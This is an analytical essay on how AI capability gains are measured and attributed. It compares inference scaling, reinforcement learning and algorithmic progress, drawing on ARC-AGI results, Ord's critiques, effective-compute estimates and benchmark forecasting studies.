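ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles that are easy for most people but were long very hard for language models. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested a preview of o3, and its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called the result a "step-function increase in AI capabilities".

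OpenAI asked for tests at two levels of compute. With six samples per puzzle, o3 scored 75.7% at an estimated cost of $26 per task. With 1,024 samples, it scored 87.5% at an estimated $4,560 per task. Both settings used about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the extra compute went into more attempts rather than longer ones. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task.

The first and second settings are points on the same curve. A 172-fold increase in compute raised the score by 11.8 points, or 5.3 points for each tenfold increase. The return is low partly because a score near 100% has little room to rise. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that the curve for a single model typically flattens as its reasoning time increases. Extra spending sometimes brings no improvement. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* lists o3 at 6.5% for $0.83 per task and o3-pro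 at 4.9% for $7.55.

The step from o1 to o3 is harder to interpret. o1's best score was 32%, so measured by date, the score rose more than 55 points in about three months. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Toby Ord objected that nobody had tested the two models at the same cost. The cheaper o3 setting used more than ten times as much inference compute as the cheapest version of o1, and the expensive setting used more than 1,000 times as much. He estimated that the cost of a given result was falling fourfold a year, with algorithms improving threefold and hardware 1.4-fold. At that rate a thousandfold reduction takes five years, so on his account OpenAI had shown what people would be able to buy for an ordinary price in about 2030.

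ARC Prize had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that no amount of extra compute would have brought GPT-4 to such a score. Both claims can be true, since ARC Prize compared o3 with GPT-4 and the objection compares it with o1. Ord thought the points for o1-preview, o1 and o3 followed different curves. He estimated that o1 matched o1-preview's performance at about a third of the cost. He suspected a similar improvement in o3 but couldn't confirm it without tests at overlapping costs.

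OpenAI had also trained the preview, but not o1, on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize did not test a version without that training. In April 2025, OpenAI released a different version of o3, which scored 41% at low compute and 53% at medium, according to The Decoder. A plot of only the models available to customers would show a much smaller jump, four months later.

Even the preview's estimated cost has changed. The first estimates were about $20 per task for the cheaper setting and $3,000 for the expensive one. Ord (2025) reported in April that ARC Prize had raised them tenfold after switching to o1-pro's prices. ARC Prize later used o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, which lowered the estimates to the present figures. These revisions barely affect the ratio of 172 between the two settings, but they do affect any comparison with another model's cost.

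### The same inference compute for both models

A smooth curve for o1 describes a single method, as OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 did, so it doesn't show that o1 continued GPT-4o's curve. Testing whether it did requires giving GPT-4o as much inference compute as o1 and comparing their scores.

OpenAI's table comes close to this. Voting over 64 samples, which takes 64 times as much compute as one sample, raised GPT-4o's AIME score by 4.1 points. A single answer from o1 scored 61 points higher than that vote. OpenAI doesn't disclose how long the answers were, but o1 was well ahead at equal compute unless one of its answers took more than 64 times as much compute as one of GPT-4o's. Even if it did, GPT-4o gained only 2.3 points per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate it would have needed 27 more tenfold increases to catch up, so reasoning training clearly shifted the curve here.

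Voting is a poor way to use compute on hard problems, however. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer 15% of the time. As it produces more samples, the wrong answer becomes more likely to win the vote. If a checker can recognise a correct answer, the same model has a 99.9% chance of succeeding with 64 independent attempts, because only one of them needs to be right.

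*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024), which Ord compares with o1, measured the effect of a checker by running ordinary language models up to thousands of times on each problem and taking the best solution. On several benchmarks, the share of problems solved rose from about 20% to about 80% in nearly a straight line on a logarithmic axis. The straight lines in OpenAI's charts therefore can't show that o1 does anything better than repeated guessing. Ord supposed that it did, because otherwise OpenAI would hardly have needed so long to develop it.

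Reasoning models also benefit from a checker. OpenAI entered a version of o1 with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it scored 213 points with the 50 submissions per problem that the rules allow. With 10,000 submissions, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal, even without a method for choosing among its attempts. So if the older model gets a checker and the newer one doesn't, some of the newer model's lead will disappear. The comparison without a checker is closer to ordinary use, because people asking questions don't already have the answers.

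*Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (Ord, October 2025) makes the most careful comparison at equal inference compute. Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was the base for training 3.7. He plotted the newer model's score against the number of tokens it wrote, drew a line through those points, and measured the gain at equal length as the older model's distance below the line. The rest of the improvement came from letting the newer model write more.

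| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Further gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the newer model generated up to 30 times as much text as the older one. Ord concluded that most of the gain from reasoning training comes from using more compute on each answer. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had used the same data and attributed about half of the gain to the training itself. They had measured the benefit of training by switching off the newer model's reasoning, but even then it generated about twice as much text as the older model. Ord's method corrects for that difference.

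His result covers only one pair of models, and he had to assume one was the base of the other. If Anthropic had also improved the base, the true gain from reinforcement learning at equal length would be even smaller. His straight line is doubtful near 0%, where a real curve flattens out, but he reports that longer reasoning still accounted for the larger part of the gain when he used an S-shaped curve.

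Ord's division depends on the amount of compute at which he compares the models. At the older model's usual reasoning length, the shift was 4 to 9 points. At 30 times that length, the older model has no score to compare, because nobody had trained it to use such a long chain of reasoning. GPT-4o's results suggest that extra compute would have helped it very little without a checker. If so, most of the "further gain" is also a shift when measured at the higher level of compute. Training made the curve steeper, so the gap between the models widens as compute increases. A user who can pay 30 times as much per answer gets nearly all of the improvement, rather than only the small part available at the usual length.

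Models can also be compared by price. On ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize lists xAI's Grok 3 at 5.5% for $0.0093 per task, and Grok 3 Mini, a smaller reasoning model, at 16.5% for $0.0099 on its low setting. The reasoning model scored three times as high for 6% more money. It is presumably cheaper per token and can write more for the same price, so similar spending does not necessarily mean similar computation.

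### More spending within the calendar trend

Extra inference compute also contributes to the trend by date. The "Pro" versions of OpenAI's models use more compute on each answer, and they account for five of the 13 records that define the line for reasoning models in Epoch AI's September 2026 data. The Pro version scored higher than the standard version by 0.3 points for GPT-5, 1.8 for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4, and 3.0 for GPT-5.5.

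Three points are about 11 weeks of progress at the current rate, so a developer can appear that far ahead by selling a more expensive setting. The intervals for each pair overlap, and the difference may have grown partly by chance. The steep trend doesn't depend on these versions, though. The last record in the data, 162.5 in June 2026, belongs to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which isn't one of them. Nobody can place it on an inference axis without figures for the compute it used per answer.

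### Exponential costs and falling prices

Ord's more general objection concerns the logarithmic horizontal axis in OpenAI's charts. A straight line on these charts means that each further gain of the same size multiplies the compute required by the same factor. It doesn't mean exponential progress, as it would if the vertical axis were the logarithmic one. If 100 times the compute takes a model from 20% to 80%, as Ord finds is common, then each 10-point gain takes 2.15 times as much compute as the last.

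In the Forethought essay, he called an exponentially rising need for compute the usual sign of brute force, though he added that refined methods can have it too. A new model that moves the curve to the left reduces the compute needed by a constant factor, which he considered useful but modest. He would be more impressed by a steeper curve, or one that levelled off at a higher score. His example was alpha-beta pruning, which lets game-playing programs skip hopeless lines of play. It halves the exponent of the compute needed, so a search that would have examined a trillion positions examines about a million.

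Pretraining has the same kind of curve, since its gains also come from multiplying compute. A developer can spread the cost of pretraining over all the model's users but has to pay for inference each time the model answers.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the burden doesn't last, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. Small models learn from the outputs of large ones, developers train models to reason more briefly, and hardware improves. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs generally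 fall five- to tenfold a year.

For ARC-AGI-1, the cost fell much faster than either side expected. AnotherWrapper (2026), a site that compiles benchmark results and prices, lists a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. ARC Prize verified that result at $0.52 per task. Google released the model 14 months after the o3 test, and it beat o3's best score at about one nine-thousandth of the cost. Compared with the cheaper o3 setting, the cost fell fiftyfold and the score rose by 22 points. At Epoch AI's general rate, the cost would have fallen by a factor of 7 to 15 over 14 months.

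ARC-AGI-1 may be an unusually favourable case. Its puzzles had been a public target for years, and Epoch AI warns that small models trained on the outputs of larger ones do especially well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere. The benchmark also no longer separates the best models. In November 2026 AnotherWrapper listed both GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 98.5%, although GPT-6 Astra cost $50 per million output tokens and Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $3.75.

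New results may be getting more expensive even as the price of old ones falls. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that a higher bill alone doesn't show this, because newer models also do larger tasks. It proposes measuring cost as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same work. If last year's model spent $10 on a job for which a person would charge $100, and this year's spends $40 on a $400 job, the bill has quadrupled but the fraction is still a tenth. Redwood Research would call this inference scaling only if the fraction had risen, and it suspected that most of the progress in 2025 came with the fraction unchanged.

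ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of the puzzles, applies a similar standard to actions instead of money. Models have to explore an unfamiliar environment, and ARC Prize compares the number of moves they make with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* finds that once a leading model understands how an environment works, it generally needs about as many moves as a person. Counting moves would reveal a model that solved the puzzles by trying everything, regardless of what its tokens cost.

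### Reinforcement learning catching up with pretraining

The steeper calendar trend may be temporary, arising because developers used so little reinforcement learning at first. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on reinforcement learning was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise spending to hundreds of millions and billions. Epoch AI reports that o3, which came out four months after o1, used ten times as much training compute, which almost certainly refers to reinforcement learning.

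At that rate, reinforcement learning compute grows by three orders of magnitude a year until it matches pretraining compute. After that, it can grow no faster than total training compute, which Epoch AI put at about fourfold a year, or 0.6 orders of magnitude. If each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute brings the same gain in capability, the yearly gain from reinforcement learning then falls to a fifth of what it was. Plotted against date, capability would rise steeply for a year or two, then return to roughly its earlier slope from a higher starting point. Epoch AI thought reinforcement learning might catch up with pretraining within about a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow afterwards.

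Some developers may have reached that point by mid-2025. In its notes on training compute, Epoch AI estimates that o3's reinforcement learning used about 10% as much compute as its pretraining. For Grok 4, released that July, a slide from xAI implied 100%, and Epoch AI assumed a figure between the two. Grok 4 scored 7.8 points more than Grok 3. If both had the same pretraining, as Epoch AI assumes, xAI got that gain by at most doubling total compute. Another tenfold rise in reinforcement learning would take a much larger increase, multiplying the total by more than five if Grok 4 was already at 100%.

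The index does not yet show the predicted slowdown. From o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, the frontier rose at 14.8 points a year. From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose at 14.9. Ten months is a short test, and most developers don't publish how much reinforcement learning they use, so the catching up may have taken longer than the figures for Grok 4 suggest. Epoch AI had also allowed that better data and algorithms might have caused most of the progress, in which case the growth of compute would matter less.

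Models that reach similar scores with little reinforcement learning support that possibility. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra performed about as well as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and its reinforcement learning used less than 1% of the compute of its original pretraining. But Nvidia had first trained it on R1's written reasoning, so its small budget is weak evidence of how much compute a frontier developer needs for reinforcement learning. Frontier developers may also run short of problems, since reinforcement learning requires many difficult questions whose answers a computer can check.

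In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord expects poor returns from reinforcement learning even while there is still compute available to scale it. In OpenAI's two o1 charts, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The slope for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so Ord concludes that matching the effect of 100 times the inference compute takes about 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. He predicts that increases of that size will soon be impractical, and that most further gains from reinforcement learning will need far longer reasoning for each answer.

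Epoch AI doubts the figure of 10,000 because it comes from a few points on axes without numbers. It also cites a much smaller experiment in which a better training algorithm more than doubled the slope. The drop from 43 million tokens to 5 million on FrontierMath shows that reasoning doesn't have to get longer for a fixed result, but it doesn't refute Ord's prediction, which is about results that no model has reached yet.

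Epoch AI largely agrees with him on those. It thinks reinforcement learning has let models do some tasks, including many in METR's tests, that an older model could not do with any amount of inference compute. It thinks this happened mainly because the training taught models to make use of longer outputs. For such a task the older model's curve never reaches the newer model's score, so a comparison at equal inference compute would count the whole gain as a shift, even though the newer model needed a much larger budget to achieve it.

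## Counting better algorithms as extra compute

Models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 scored far higher than their training compute would predict. Some researchers account for this by changing the compute axis. They estimate how much extra compute the old method would have needed for the same gain, and add that amount to the compute the developer actually used.

### Turning a better method into compute

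Suppose a new method reaches a certain score with C FLOP. The compute-equivalent gain, G, is the factor by which the old method's compute would have to grow to match it:

old method's score with G × C FLOP = new method's score with C FLOP

The new model's effective compute is then G × C.

In an invented example, the old method scores 120 with 10^24 FLOP and 130 with 10^25, while the new method scores 125 with 10^24. The old method would reach 125 halfway between its two points on a logarithmic axis, at about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The new method's gain is therefore a factor of 3.2, and the new model's effective compute is 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the gain is the same at every scale, a run of 10^25 FLOP with the new method counts as 3.2 × 10^25 and should score 135. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) explains that, under this assumption, a better method moves the whole line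 on a graph of capability against compute to the left without changing its slope.

In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Epoch AI applied the idea to o1. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models, then found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, this was about 9 times GPT-4o's compute. Other benchmarks and pairs of models, including Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, gave multiples between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they started from.

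That figure of 10 partly reflects longer answers, as Ord's dispute with Epoch AI over the two Claude models showed, and it varies with the task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget, the gain was four times as large on a mock mathematics contest as on GPQA Diamond. On about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked, including one that tests guessing where a photograph was taken, reasoning models did essentially no better than ordinary ones. o1's effective compute is therefore about nine times GPT-4o's for science questions but may be about the same for locating photographs.

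The conversion can also describe a training run that nobody could carry out. Epoch AI notes that there isn't enough text for pretraining runs many orders of magnitude larger than today's. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* counts reinforcement learning among the changes that can't really be expressed as efficiency. That seems right for tasks that the old method would never learn. For other tasks, the comparison makes sense because a smaller model with the new training can match a larger one without it.

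### Splitting the capability index in two

To apply the conversion to many models at once, a researcher has to separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods. This is difficult because both have grown together. Ho and colleagues, who developed the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, start from the equation

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the return to compute, and b is the quality of the method, including the data.

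They first estimate k within Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families, because the models in each family share a training method but differ in size and compute. The average k across the three families is 0.168. On their original scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so one unit is about 23 points on today's index. A tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about 9 points.

The second step subtracts the compute term from each model's score, leaving b, which rose by 0.297 units a year among the leading models. Matching a year of better methods without changing the method would take about 6 times as much compute (e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168)). The whole frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, so better methods account for slightly more than half of the progress.

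The rate of 6 times a year is very uncertain, mainly because the three families give different values of k. Ho and colleagues also calculated the rate for the models with the highest b at each date, whether or not these had the highest scores, and got a central estimate of 9 times a year.

| Family used to estimate k | Index points per tenfold increase in compute | Yearly gain, highest-scoring models (95% interval) | Yearly gain, models with the highest b (95% interval) |
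|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | about 9 | 5× (2 to 10) | 8× (6 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | about 10 | 4× (1 to 10) | 4× (3 to 6) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | about 6 | 20× (7 to 50) | 30× (20 to 40) |

A low k produces a high rate because, when extra compute adds little capability, it takes a lot of compute to match the gain that compute doesn't explain. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to leave it out. With it included, the ranges are 1 to 50 times a year for the highest-scoring models and 3 to 40 for those with the highest b. All three families come from one developer and none is a reasoning model, so applying the same k to o1 or GPT-5 is also a guess.

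Other methods don't narrow the range. Epoch AI collected estimates for pretraining that run from 1.1 to 300 times a year, including error bars. In one simple check, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU than the much older GPT-3, which used the same amount of training compute. This suggests 2 to 5 times a year. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes post-training, is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

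The highest rates usually measure how quickly other developers catch up. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draws a line for each capability level through the models that set a new low for the compute needed to reach it. The 60× figure is an average across these lines, with subjective weights. But once a strong model exists, developers can distil smaller ones from it. DistilBERT, an early example cited by Epoch AI, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models because part of the compute behind them was used to train the teacher.

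### An axis on which nothing can jump

The most serious objection to effective compute is that it can be circular, because calculating the multiplier from the score it is supposed to explain makes any jump disappear. DeepSeek-R1 scored 6.6 points more than V3 on nearly the same compute. At 9 points per tenfold increase, that gain is equivalent to about five times the compute, and moving R1 to the right by that factor puts it exactly on the old line. If R1 had gained 20 points instead, the factor would have been about 170, and R1 would still have been on the line.

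The same problem affects the split into k and b. Because b is whatever compute leaves unexplained, the two parts always add up to the observed score, so their agreement with the data is no evidence that the split is right. The jump is also still present in the list of multipliers, and judging whether a multiplier was unusually large for its date requires the calendar axis again.

The axis becomes informative if the multiplier comes from somewhere else. One option is to fix it before the release, by extending the earlier rate of algorithmic progress. If methods improve by a constant factor each year, then

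log(effective compute) = log(physical compute) + log(yearly gain) × years

Effective compute is then a mix of the compute and calendar axes, and a model counts as a jump only if it performs better than expected from its compute and date together.

For a model whose compute is on schedule, this prediction matches the calendar trend, however progress is split between compute and methods. The split matters when a model's compute is unusually high or low, and uncertainty about it then makes the prediction imprecise. By Ho and colleagues' central estimate, a model released a year later with the same compute should score about 7 points higher, but their range runs from 2 to 11, so only a large departure from the prediction would stand out. R1's gain does stand out, because even the highest rate predicts an increase of less than one point over the 25 days between V3 and R1.

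Another option is to measure the gain on one set of tasks and use it to predict performance on another. If reasoning training improves results on science questions as much as nine times the compute would, o1 should be as good at identifying where photographs were taken as a GPT-4o with nine times the compute. Reasoning models do poorly on that task, which suggests that the prediction would fail and that the gain was specific to certain tasks. Calculating a separate multiplier for each benchmark could not have shown this.

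A developer's third option is to train small models with the old and new methods, measure the gain, and apply it to the large run. This works only if the gain is the same at both scales.

### Looking for a factor of 22,000

There is reason to doubt that methods have improved tenfold a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which is almost six years older. Epoch AI finds this hard to believe because the two models' designs are not that different.

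Ho, Besiroglu and others made a similar claim in 2024, estimating that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the improvements behind that gain. They began with ablations, experiments that replace one component of a model with an older version and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. Their test model had only 3.6 million parameters and was a Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models.

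Most of the components made little difference. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from normalising the network's internal signals earlier in each layer. A newer optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, gave a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of representing word order gave 1.44. Changing the schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, made a difference of less than 5%.

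The gains from separate improvements also don't multiply as expected. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, the older type of network that Transformers replaced after 2017. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient, but they measured 7.9 times. They compare this to testing a modern car's engine by swapping in one from a Model T. The old engine would perform worse there than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test exaggerates how much the new engine contributed.

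They then included estimates from other research for changes they couldn't easily test: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. That brings the total to about 76, which is 290 times smaller than 22,000.

### Gains that grow with compute

The missing factor could come from improvements that matter more in larger training runs. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes, up to 20.5 million parameters for LSTMs and 29 million for Transformers. They fitted each type with the kind of curve that OpenAI had used to forecast GPT-4's loss,

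loss − 1.9 = A × compute^(−a)

where 1.9 is the irreducible loss. The exponent a was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern Transformers. A Transformer's loss therefore falls faster as compute grows, and its advantage widens. To reach one level of loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach a lower level, it needed 29 times as much. On these curves, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

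By contrast, the exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089 when Gundlach and colleagues reversed the main changes made to Transformers since 2017. They also found little difference in slope between the two optimisers.

The other change whose benefit grows with scale is a new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. In 2020 Kaplan and others at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. In 2022 Hoffmann and others at DeepMind found that model and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule now known as the Chinchilla scaling law. If the later rule is right, following the earlier one wastes a larger share of compute in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives a gain from switching rules of about 1.8 at 10^21 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and 18 at 10^24. They don't know which rule each developer followed, so these are gains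 for a developer who would otherwise have followed the earlier one.

At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues' figure for 2023, the extended curves give a total gain of 3,360-fold over LSTMs. The switch to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, the new rule 3.7, and everything else together 2.6. Because these factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms, which attributes 72% of the gain to the switch and 88% to the switch and the new rule together.

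### Measured progress without new methods

If this is right, part of the improvement that researchers attribute to time comes from rising compute. Suppose an old method gains 8 points per tenfold increase in compute and a new one gains 10, and the two are equal at 10^20 FLOP. At 10^22 FLOP the new method leads by 4 points, and the old method would need 3.2 times the compute to match it. At 10^25 FLOP the lead is 10 points, and the old method would need 18 times the compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, going from 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP takes about 4.3 years. Over that time, a researcher would measure algorithmic progress of about 1.5 times a year, even though nobody had changed the method.

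The measured rate also depends on which old method serves as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with increasing compute. The models' efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their gain over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of 2. Since both figures describe the same models, a high rate relative to an old method doesn't mean that today's methods are improving.

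A single efficiency multiplier therefore can't be accurate for training runs of every size. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for someone training with 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms improved efficiency by a factor of only about 20, less than the factor of 32 they attribute to hardware over ten years. A multiplier measured on small models before a release would be too low for the full run, so the finished model could look like a jump on the effective-compute axis even though its method had worked as expected at that scale. Ho and colleagues' equation has a related weakness, because it uses the same k for all methods and counts any change in slope as a rise in b. They acknowledge that efficiency might improve faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but they had too little data to test this.

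### How far the small models can be trusted

Experiments measured the widening gap between LSTMs and Transformers, but the figure of 3,360 is an extrapolation. According to Epoch AI, the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP for Transformers and below 10^17 for LSTMs, so the estimate for 2023 extends the LSTM curve by more than five orders of magnitude. Even that extension falls well short of the frontier, since GPT-4 used about 1,600 times the compute level used in the 2023 estimate. Epoch AI also notes that the dependence on scale could change as scale increases.

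Small errors in the exponents can change the total gain greatly over such a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues tried making the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller while keeping the losses at 10^16 FLOP as measured, and the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they didn't hold the losses fixed, it ranged from 17 to more than 2 million. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total in every case, so their 88% share is less sensitive to these errors than the total of 3,360. The estimate has also changed as the research developed. In February 2026 Epoch AI quoted an extrapolated gain of over 20,000 at 10^23 FLOP, about six times the 3,360. By the present curves, the larger training run accounts for only about a factor of two of that difference.

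The LSTM is the weakest part of the comparison, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. With better settings, an LSTM might improve faster as it grows, which would shrink the gap. The target of 22,000 is also uncertain. Whitfill has argued that the method behind it overestimates progress, perhaps by a factor of ten. In that case, the extrapolated gains would exceed the total they were meant to explain.

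Better data is a competing explanation. Epoch AI thinks it may account for much of the recent improvement, but Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on it. Methods that help only at larger scale can't explain R1's gain over V3, or why capabilities kept rising in a year when, by Epoch AI's account, training compute grew little. The newest LLaMA family has the lowest return to compute of the LLaMA families, so these benchmark scores show no sign that the slope has kept getting steeper since Transformers became dominant. Scale dependence may be mostly a feature of two past changes, and data and post-training may be responsible for more of the progress since.

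### The residual in economic models

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the problem formally. Models of AI progress usually assume

capability = A × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Nobody observes A directly, so researchers calculate it as capability divided by T. Economists estimate productivity in a similar way, as the growth in output that measured inputs don't explain. As an extreme alternative, Cunningham and colleagues propose

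capability = min(A, T) × T

so that better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. Suppose A is 1,000 and T is 10. Capability is then 100, and a researcher using the first formula would calculate A as 10. If T rises to 50, capability rises to 2,500 and the calculated A rises to 50. Measured efficiency has grown fivefold, exactly as fast as compute, while the algorithms have stayed the same. If compute then stops growing, no new algorithm can raise capability above 2,500.

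Cunningham and colleagues regard the evidence against the first formula as conclusive. That is fair for small training runs, but for frontier models the conclusion still depends on the extrapolation. Their main calculation keeps the simpler assumption that algorithms and compute matter only through their product. It uses a return of 6.5 index points each time compute grows by a factor of e, or about 15 points per tenfold increase. The LLaMA families give about 9 points per tenfold increase. The higher figure comes from a regression across Epoch AI's models. If that regression doesn't adjust for release date, the figure probably also includes some of the benefit of better methods.

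Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) also suggests a reason why past progress might have favoured large training runs. Developers were rapidly increasing their compute, so they had good reason to look for methods that work well at large scale. If compute stopped growing, they could look for methods that get more out of a fixed amount, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The paper therefore treats scale dependence as only weak evidence that past rates of algorithmic progress are a poor guide to future ones. Frontier compute grew throughout the period covered by estimates of past progress, so those estimates can't show how quickly methods would improve without that growth.

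## Whether date or compute predicts capability better, and what data exist

A direct way to compare the calendar and compute axes is to see which gives better forecasts. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six ways of predicting a language model's benchmark performance, three starting from its release date and three from its pretraining compute.

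### Six methods and a backtest

Two of the methods fit an S-shaped curve that predicts a benchmark score directly from the date or the logarithm of compute. The other four first fit a straight line from the input to a measure of general capability, then use an S-shaped curve, like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, to predict the score from capability.

Pimpale and colleagues used one of two measures for the intermediate capability. The first is a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick which of two models' answers they prefer. The second, called PC-1, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best captures how models differ overall.

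Developers often train a small model on more data than is efficient, because a small model is cheaper to run. Pimpale and colleagues therefore also adjusted the compute figures, using the smallest amount of compute that would reach the same loss under the Chinchilla scaling law. Their figures leave out compute used for reinforcement learning and inference.

They fitted the first step only to frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model, or no model with less compute, had beaten. R², the share of the variation that a line accounts for, was above 0.91 for both inputs and both measures of capability. Part of this close fit comes from the selection, because each frontier model must score at least as high as the one before it.

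For the backtest, Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard into four groups by release date. To predict each group after the first, they fitted each method to all the earlier groups. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points.

| Test | From compute | From date |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, one step | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Frontier models, through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
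| Frontier models, through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |
| All models, one step | 10.2 | 14.6 |

For frontier models, date predicts capability better than compute in both two-step methods and about as well in the one-step method. Across all models, compute predicts it better, probably because developers release small and large models that differ in compute but not in release month. Frontier models from the same period tend to use similar amounts of compute, so compute loses this advantage, while date also reflects improvements in how models are built. The exact margins are unreliable because each test group contained few frontier models and some test periods lasted only two months.

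Predicting from date through PC-1 was the most accurate method. For their actual forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used the second most accurate, from date through Elo, because almost every public frontier model has an Arena rating but some lack the benchmark scores needed for PC-1. They ruled out compute because most frontier developers no longer publish it.

### How the forecasts turned out

Pimpale and colleagues made two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked software benchmark. One assumed a simple scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), and the other used the best public results with any scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best one. For January 2026, they predicted 54% with the simple scaffold and 87% for the best results. They expected the best results to reach 90% around March 2026, with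 a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027.

The second forecast seems to have been about right. *Claude Mythos vs GPT-6 2026*, a blog post for software developers, lists 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered by invitation only, and 88.7% for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April 2026. A blog is weak evidence, and scores this close to 100% can't rise much further even if capability has exceeded the forecast. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models might make their predictions too low, but any error on this benchmark was small.

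The other forecasts are harder to judge. Testing the 54% forecast would require running newer models on the same simple scaffold. For RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, the best guess for matching human experts was December 2026, but the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so almost any outcome would fit it.

A successful forecast by date doesn't show that compute would have done worse. To forecast from compute, forecasters must first predict how much compute future models will use. They usually do this by extending its growth over time, which makes the result largely a forecast by date as well.

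### Why both axes fit

Compute has grown so steadily that a model's release date gives a rough idea of how much compute it used. Epoch AI tested this by starting from GPT-3 and assuming constant growth. At fourfold growth a year, the largest model should have used 1 × 10^25 FLOP by the release of GPT-4 and 4 × 10^25 by the release of Google's Gemini Ultra nine months later. At fivefold growth, the figures are 3 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25. Epoch AI estimates that the two models used 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25, so the predictions from both growth rates are within a factor of two.

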